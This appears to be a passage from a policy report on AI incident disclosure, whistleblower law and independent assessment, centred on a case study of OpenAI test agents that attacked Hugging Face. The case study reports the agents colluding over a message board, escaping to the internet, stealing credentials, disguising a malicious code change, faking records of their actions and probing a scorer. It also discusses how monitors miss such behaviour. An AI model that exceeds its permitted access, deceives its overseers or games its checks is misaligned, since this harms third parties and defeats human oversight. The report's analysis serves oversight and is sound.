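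An earlier study, *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013), separated the content of reporting rules from their enforcement. It covered 56 countries from 2001 to 2009, when many of them made international accounting standards compulsory. In the EU, liquidity gains were limited to five countries (Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK) that also made substantial changes to enforcement at about the same time, such as creating a new supervisory agency or reviewing companies' accounts without waiting for a complaint. Liquidity in those countries rose by 18% to 23%. Countries that adopted the standards without such changes gained little, even if they had strong legal systems.

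Some companies had already adopted the international standards voluntarily, so the new requirement changed little for them. Their shares also became more liquid, but only in the countries that changed enforcement. Japan strengthened enforcement without adopting the standards, and liquidity rose there too. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the new standards were unlikely to be an important cause of the gains, though other reforms made at the same time might have contributed.

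The two studies support the claim that disclosure and enforcement are complements, but they don't prove it. A full test would compare countries that introduced both new standards and new enforcement, only one of the two, or neither. Governments would also need to have made the two choices independently. According to the 2013 paper, such data don't exist. Japan's experience doesn't show that enforcement works without disclosure, because Japanese companies already had to follow national accounting rules.

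AI has no established equivalent of accounting rules for enforcement to build on, and no share price that responds within days to a more reliable system card. Still, the evidence gives legislators reason for caution about adding to what developers must publish. California could gain more from having officials ask for the evidence behind published claims than from requiring another section in safety frameworks.

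### How incidents in 2026 became public

The table lists 2026 cases for which someone has documented how the information came out. It isn't a complete list of incidents at the four developers.

| Incident | When it happened | When others learned of it | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that METR collected in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Pilot covered 16 February to 16 March | METR's report came out on 19 May | The assessor, though some cases were already in developers' system cards |
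| Reported link between Anthropic's AI and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran | First half of 2026 | First half of 2026 | The press |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' real systems during cyber tests | From April | Public on 30 July | The developer |
| OpenAI's model enters a portal of Australia's Medicare | 18 June | Australian government told on 10 September | The developer |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Public on 16 July | The victim |
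| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acts outside the AI Security Institute's simulated network | 25 to 28 July | Public by 4 August | The assessor and the developer, in separate accounts |
| OpenAI's model breaks into a real website during Irregular's tests | No date published; Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Public on 4 August | The developer |

A developer was the first to disclose three of the seven cases, but in the Irregular case OpenAI learned of the problem from its assessor. OpenAI published that case six days after Irregular told it, and the Institute's case one day after the Institute did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. When Dario Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. In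 either case, a duty to disclose would have achieved little until the company found out what its models had done.

Google and Meta appear only in the METR entry, but that doesn't show whether they had fewer incidents than the others. Their monitors may have missed some, or the companies may not have disclosed what they found. Some harms also become public through lawsuits. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives who later killed themselves.

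Published accounts can also leave out facts that a table like this needs. OpenAI reported that the Institute had identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving models from another lab. OpenAI didn't name the lab, so a reader who relied on its account couldn't assign those 17 events to a developer. It also gave no date for the break-in during Irregular's tests, so readers can't calculate how long the website's owner went without a warning.

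A table of disclosed incidents doesn't show how many remain undisclosed, so six published incidents could be all of a company's incidents or a small fraction of them. California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents at OpenAI alone, far more than the table lists for all four developers.

An assessor with access to internal records could estimate the missing number with a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a company's monitors find 30 incidents, an assessor searching separately finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The assessor found a third of the incidents the company knew about. If she also found a third of all incidents, there were 60 in total, and 20 of them are on neither list. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same kind of incident, for example because neither covers experimental training runs.

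### What publication costs

Publishing a weakness can help attackers exploit it. In its account of the Institute's tests, OpenAI described how GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, and had put attack code on a server reachable from the internet. The server was gone by the time OpenAI described this. The usual remedy is to repair the weakness first, publish a general description, and give the exact method only to an authority and the people at risk. The authority should also set a publication date, because a company could otherwise delay publication indefinitely by not repairing the weakness.

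Readers need the questions to repeat a test, but once the questions are public, developers may train new models on them, deliberately or not, and the scores will stop measuring ability. A developer can instead publish a sample of the questions and give the complete set to an assessor, who reruns the test and reports whether the published score was correct.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Staufer and colleagues recommend redaction, which companies already use in the documents they publish when they first sell shares. An index or a regulator can also ask for less detail. Wan and colleagues, for example, asked for only the five largest sources of each type of training data. When a company redacts evidence, readers need to know how much the conclusion depended on it. METR explained this in its October assessment of Anthropic.

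Full reporting also takes time, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this could burden small assessors or delay urgent work. An assessor could save some of that time by reusing the parts of an audit card that rarely change, such as her background and funding.

Companies that report candidly are penalised when their rivals stay silent, and this is the hardest deterrent to remove. Stanford's researchers contacted 23 companies, and ten that didn't take part, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, received no score. A company that expects a poor score may therefore do better by declining. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

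The researchers partly countered this by using public information to score six companies that hadn't submitted reports, including Anthropic and xAI. Legislators can go further by requiring the same disclosures from every developer. On many subjects, Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open, and suggest that governments consider intervening.

Even if all developers have the same reporting duties, incident counts will be unfair to a company with good monitoring. Suppose one developer has 40 incidents in a year and publishes the 32 it detects, while another has 100 but detects and publishes only 5. The second looks more than six times safer. To correct for this, an overseer could have assessors plant harmless test incidents at both companies and publish the share that each company's monitors catch. If those shares were 80% and 5%, readers could divide each company's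 published count by its share to get the true totals of 40 and 100. The correction works only if the planted incidents are about as hard to detect as real ones, so someone other than the developer should design them.

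## Protecting employees and outside researchers who report problems

A developer decides what goes into its system card, and an outside assessor usually needs the developer's permission to publish confidential evidence. But employees and independent researchers can report a danger without waiting for the developer to disclose it. An engineer can take a suppressed test result to an authority, and a researcher who gets past a public chatbot's safeguards can tell anyone. The developer can deter them by firing the engineer, or by suing the researcher or closing her account, so both kinds of reporting need legal protection.

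Employees can expose findings that managers left out of a report, and dangers from models that only the company uses. Outside researchers can expose only problems they can find in released products, but they can publish steps that others can repeat, so readers don't have to trust them. An employee's claim often rests on internal documents, so someone with the power to demand those documents has to check it.

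### What the law protects at each step

An employee who finds a problem usually tells a manager first, then perhaps the board or a safety committee, then an authority, and the public last. The table compares her protection under SB 53, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, and the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Congress hasn't passed the Senate bill.

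| | SB 53 (California) | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, and people who work for contractors or suppliers, including former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's rules for developers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced model |
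| Report to a manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report to the board or a safety committee | Yes, if the recipient has authority over the employee, or is a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Yes | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the recipient works for the company and can act |
| Report to an authority | State attorney general or a federal authority | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, any member of Congress |
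| Report to the public | No | Yes, if authorities fail to act within three to six months, the danger is imminent, or a report to them would risk retaliation or probably fail | No |

California also requires large developers to let covered staff report problems anonymously within the company, and to send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). Without the summaries, a warning might never get past the managers who would have to delay a release.

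Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. In a letter of 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote that months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier congressional letter left these warnings out. If the employees had used the formal channel, a summary should have reached the directors within about three months.

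SB 53 protects an employee who reports a problem outside the company only if the report goes to a recipient the law lists. The list includes the attorney general but not the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives developers' own incident reports.

### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report illegal conduct. The current and former employees who signed the open letter of June 2024 objected that many of the risks they feared involved conduct that wasn't yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it's unclear, for example, whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body.

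SB 53 closes only part of this gap. Suppose an engineer believes that an unreleased model could help someone contaminate a small town's water and make 30 people seriously ill. That falls below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the danger alone doesn't give her protection. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the company's framework promised a test for such attacks and managers skipped it, she can report the broken promise, however small the danger. Public disclosure and whistleblower protection therefore complement each other, because a more detailed framework gives employees more to report, though this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

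The EU directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. A provider that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law.

The federal bill would protect the engineer even if the company had broken no law, which LawAI, a legal research group, considers the bill's most important feature. The bill borrows the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal civil servants, but adds that the company must have failed to respond appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete this added condition. They argue that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure. The problem is real but perhaps smaller than they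 suggest, because the bill also protects anyone who reasonably believes that the conduct qualifies. The engineer could therefore be protected even if she was wrong about the company's response.

An employee who wins under the bill would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. But much of the pay at a frontier developer comes as shares, and Gitau and colleagues warn that courts haven't settled how to treat shares an employee hasn't yet earned. Suppose an engineer with a salary of $400,000 is out of work for a year in which she would also have earned $1.5 million in shares. If she wins but the court ignores the shares, she gets $800,000 in double pay, which leaves her $1.1 million worse off than if she had kept quiet. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company, risking nearly $2 million in shares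 he had already earned, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

The bill has support from both parties but was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the Senate hadn't begun debating the defence bill by early November, after a vote to start the debate failed in July.

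### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company had been looking for the source of a news report published a month earlier about the design of its Astra model. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both sides' accounts.

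OpenAI says the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it didn't fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but didn't say what it was. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

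All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the underlying reason was that he had warned the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

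In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid model designs whose reasoning people can't read. He says he had authorisation to discuss it and removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. The spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

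Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. A court could demand the evidence, but the law would protect only some of what the researchers did. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, so messages to METR or Greenblatt would probably not be protected. Warnings to managers might be, if the researchers reasonably believed they were reporting a danger the law covers. They would then have to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissals, and OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

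Gitau and colleagues propose a rule that presumes retaliation when a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. Balesni was circulating his proposal inside OpenAI in August, less than 90 days before his dismissal. If his proposal had counted as a protected report, OpenAI would have had to rebut the presumption under this rule.

In a letter of 8 October to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors and to set out how staff may work with them. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. The House Democrats then asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and requested answers by 13 November. Three days after that deadline, OpenAI announced its agreements with METR and three other assessors. Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals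 as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not done so.

### What an audit loses when staff are afraid

Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders, as CNBC reports. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to say little.

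Caution of this kind can make a clean audit misleading. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that someone switched off a monitor for a week, and that three of the employees she interviews would know if it had happened. If each of them had a 50% chance of telling her, all three would stay silent only 12.5% of the time, so hearing nothing lowers her estimate from 20% to about 3%. If fear cuts each employee's chance of telling her to 10%, all three would stay silent 73% of the time, and her estimate falls only to about 15%. Her notes look the same in both cases, so an assessor who doesn't know how frightened the staff are may report far more confidence than the interviews support.

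Written rules would help. They could name the assessors, the approved messaging system and the subjects that are off limits, such as model architecture. They could also let staff check unclear cases with someone other than their manager. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* on thezvi, calls such rules a key early test of OpenAI's intentions. In November, Apollo Research accepted terms that require it to involve OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it, which will do little to reassure employees who have bad news to report.

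Outside assessors need protection too. A METR researcher who finds that a company misled a regulator is usually neither its employee nor its contractor, so the federal bill wouldn't cover her. Gitau and colleagues suggest extending it to anyone with non-public access to a system under a written agreement. Without that change, a company could redact her strongest evidence from the public report, and she would have no protected way to take it to an authority. They cite the whistleblower section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, as a warning about narrow definitions. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company.

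### Reporting flaws from outside

Software companies have long relied on outside researchers to find flaws in their products. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a fixed time to repair it (often 90 days), and then makes the flaw public even if the company hasn't finished the repair.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), argue that AI lags far behind software security here. A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may have nowhere to send the report, because many companies' reporting programmes cover only conventional security holes. The paper proposes three remedies:

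- Researchers should use a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it, and should follow agreed rules about what they may do while testing.
- Developers should accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise legal protection to researchers who follow the rules.
- A shared body should pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

The shared body matters more for AI than for most software, because one trick can work on several companies' models. If an independent researcher found that splitting up an attack, as in the earlier hospital case, got past the safeguards of three public chatbots, she would have to negotiate a separate deadline with each company. The first company to publish would then expose the other two. A coordinator could set one date for all of them.

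Without a legal protection called a safe harbour, a researcher who tests safeguards may break the terms of service, lose her account and perhaps face a claim under anti-hacking laws. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but it's less clear whether testing for bias or bad medical advice counts as security research. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers for good-faith safety research and not to suspend their accounts for it. The second promise matters more day to day, since a company can close an account in minutes without going to court.

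A developer's safe harbour binds only that developer. If a researcher's test leads an agent to break into someone else's server, the owner can still sue and a prosecutor can still bring charges. Testing rules should therefore require researchers to work in an isolated environment and to stop as soon as they have shown that the flaw exists.

### Leaks, malice and false alarms

OpenAI has good reason to protect its model designs, and a broad right to disclose anything to anyone would help rivals and attackers. The laws handle this mainly by limiting who may receive a report, since an official can read a secret design without publishing it. American trade-secret law already gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report a suspected violation of law, so an employee with evidence of a danger that breaks no law has less protection. Gitau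 and colleagues would also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. An employee who goes public under that standard could still leave out the steps of an attack.

Some people will report out of spite. An engineer who lost a promotion may still be right that a monitor was disabled, so it makes more sense to judge her evidence than her motives. The federal bill does not protect reports that nobody could reasonably believe, and the EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report falsehoods.

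Honest mistakes will be more common than deliberately false reports. If an authority receives 100 employee reports a year, 95 of them mistaken, and spends three working days on each, it will need 300 working days, or roughly the time of one and a half officials. That is worthwhile if even one of the other five reports identifies a problem that would have led to serious harm. An embedded assessor could shorten the work by checking the company's logs.

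Outside reports can far outnumber those from employees, because anyone can send one and AI can write it. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they would stop paying for reports of security flaws after receiving a flood of worthless AI-written ones. AI developers can screen out such reports by requiring the exact prompts and model version and rerunning the test automatically before anyone reads the report. Automatic reruns work poorly for flaws that appear only once in several hundred attempts, so researchers who report such flaws should also say how many attempts they made.

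## Which check caught what in the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and two reports published on 26 August 2026 give most of the dates. OpenAI's technical report covers what the agents did to its own systems and to Hugging Face's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why the agents did it and how they worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt worked for Redwood Research at the time.

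The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model must break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so many may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could use an internal server meant for installing software to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

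### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | Who was told | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet | An internal team at OpenAI | Not reported | That team or its managers, by stopping the training runs |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents scanning the internal network | OpenAI's incident responders, who trace it to ExploitGym and the message board | Not reported, beyond advice that the test could continue | On-call staff, by stopping the test |
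| 5 to 7 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the software server, rebuild it and resume the tests | Responders and their leaders, but the leaders don't know about the message board | JFrog, which makes the server's software | Whoever approved the restart |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents get back onto the internet and attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July | The FBI, by Hugging Face, on a date not reported | Hugging Face, which shuts the agents out on 13 July |
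| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | The public | Everyone | OpenAI, by searching its own records |
| 19 and 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI's responders | Hugging Face, on 20 July | OpenAI, which stops the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part | The public | Everyone | Authorities, customers and outside assessors |

The first warning came more than six weeks before the attack, and missing it may have affected the model as well as the server. OpenAI was training the research model while agents could still use the message board and the route to the internet. Its later reviews found that agents probed off-limits infrastructure more often as one of the training runs behind the model progressed, and that training had rewarded some of this probing. If staff had closed the route in May, the model might have been less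 likely to look for another one in July.

On 27 June the monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders correctly traced to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' activity caused the server to fail, and the next day the company opened a security incident. The leaders in charge of the incident didn't know about the message board, although responders had seen it the week before.

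Staff then treated the problem as an ordinary security flaw. They removed the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to JFrog, but these fixes didn't change the agents' tendency to search for security flaws. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC).

No OpenAI monitor raised an alert about the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that the name of an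 OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation.

Each company had part of the evidence, and they put it together within about a day of the alert. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had no alert to investigate, and the discovery would have depended on Hugging Face following up on the server's name. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI made the connection, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

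OpenAI's list of events includes no notice to a government authority, but the list covers technical events, so OpenAI may have sent one. SB 53 may not have required an incident report, because nobody died or was injured.

After OpenAI's disclosure, outsiders pressed it for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July and that the next day the company promised a technical report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint demand by fifteen states. On 29 July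 OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. OpenAI's technical report came out 36 days after the first disclosure.

### Would today's monitoring have raised the alarm?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning and actions had been running, it would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, the company already monitored many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but hadn't monitored these tests.

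The claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI had made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour for its review of the incident, so it was partly testing them on a case it had already studied. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the system it now uses, or how often the system raises false alarms. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the claim, since checking OpenAI's report wasn't part of Wijk and colleagues' job.

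More than a day's warning might also have been too little. Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, after three days on the internet. About 44 hours earlier, they had broken into someone else's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. An alert 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have protected Hugging Face but come too late for that application's owner.

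OpenAI has also changed its rules for responding to alerts. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may matter more than the better monitor, because an alert is useful only if somebody then stops the agents. On 27 June an older tool raised an alert, but the test continued.

An outside assessor could check both changes. She could run the monitor on records of ordinary work mixed with records of incidents that OpenAI's engineers hadn't used to improve it, and measure how soon it raises an alert and how many false alarms it produces. She could also trigger a few alerts without warning the staff on duty and see whether they pause anything.

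### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They could analyse so much material only because OpenAI raised its usual limits on how fast they could use its models.

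The later visits made the evidence much better. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of nearly 1,200, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators then sampled 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any assessor who receives records selected by the company should try something similar to get an idea of how much is missing.

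The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was any of them not meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in late May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that agents had gained administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster and the investigators weren't allowed to look into it. The investigation also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training,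 or OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The investigators therefore couldn't establish why the tests continued after the alert on 27 June.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they mention in the text. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

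### When a suspect reads the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or roughly 50 hours of reading, so three people couldn't have read more than a few transcripts in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

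These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the agent reviewing the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but think they might have missed some.

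This affects some findings more than others. The number of agents on the message board comes largely from a text search, which someone else could repeat without trusting GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' motives are harder to establish, because those conclusions depend on a model's summaries of very long transcripts and its selection of excerpts for the investigators. A second team could test the conclusions by giving a random sample of transcripts to a different model. OpenAI would probably refuse to send the transcripts to a rival, but it could supply one of its own older models that hadn't been involved.

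### What the outsiders added

Wijk and colleagues gave the public a much better idea of how large the incident was. They reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes the damage in detail, including commands run on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but doesn't say how many agents were involved or how many messages and files they exchanged.

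Wijk and colleagues also gave a different account of the motive from OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues wrote that agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of setting up the message board. But by their account, the agents believed that a scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject an answer found in the wrong way, so the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and OpenAI's shorter account also describes the agents' mistake.

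The agents' motive affects how to prevent another attack. If they only wanted answers, OpenAI could reduce the danger by keeping the answers off outside platforms, but agents that wanted to fool a scorer would still have a reason to break in. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would help in both cases. OpenAI says it is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken.

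The two reports also seem to conflict over the agents' records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked part of the record of its actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders or monitors read. Both could be right if the monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to alter records afterwards, none of which the investigators saw succeed. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. But a monitor that relies on recorded actions might miss a more careful fake, so OpenAI should say which record its monitors use.

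OpenAI reviewed the report by Wijk and colleagues, asked for changes and drew on the findings for its own report, which Wijk and colleagues didn't see before publication. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not always independent confirmation.

### What METR wants from a full investigation

In late July, shortly before these terms were agreed, METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants developers to keep a systematic record of incidents and let independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. METR also wants investigators to find out what caused the agents' behaviour, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged it.

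| What METR wants investigators to do | What they could do at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the conditions | Read about 1,300 transcripts, most of which had small gaps |
| Interview staff | Speak to nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Not in scope |
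| Judge whether the planned repairs address the cause | Not in scope |
| Take weeks or months | Spend six days on site |

For the deepest investigations, METR would also like developers to retrain a model without parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepts that a quicker, narrower investigation can give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was a useful investigation of this narrower kind.

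OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the research model, which it had deactivated and encrypted after the attack. But withholding it also prevented anyone from testing how the model behaves in other situations. An authority that requires investigations could let the company deactivate and encrypt a model but require the company to keep a copy that investigators could later run on isolated computers.

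### Where the checks failed to connect

In May and June, the main problem was that warnings led to too little action. A team saw the agents on the internet, and responders saw the message board, but the leaders who dealt with the July incident didn't know about it. During the attack, the problem was detection, because OpenAI wasn't applying its best monitoring to these tests. An overseer who looked only at the attack would recommend better monitors and might miss that staff hadn't acted on earlier warnings.

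OpenAI had no embedded assessors until November, so no outsider was working there in June who could have asked why a test was still running after it had set off a security alert. Employees could also have raised the problem, as two had done months before the attack, according to the House Democrats' letter. On 20 July, by contrast, internal monitoring was combined with evidence from the victim, and OpenAI quickly identified its agents.

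It's harder to know what a stronger check would have achieved. An assessor who heard about the alert in June might have agreed with the on-call staff that the test could continue. If the team that saw the agents in May had told senior managers, the managers might have repaired the server and carried on, as OpenAI did in July.

The attack also can't show whether the checks are complements, because it shows only what happened with weak monitoring and no embedded assessor. It is unrepresentative too, because people studied it closely only after the checks had failed. If a responder at OpenAI stopped a dangerous test in time, there may be no public report of it.

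OpenAI's records of other incidents could help an investigator see whether warnings usually failed to reach the right people or whether July was an exception. The records would need to show who first noticed each incident, whom that person told and how long the agents kept running. California says OpenAI has told it of more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of its agents.

### California's lawsuit

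California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. No court has ruled on his claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two legal grounds:

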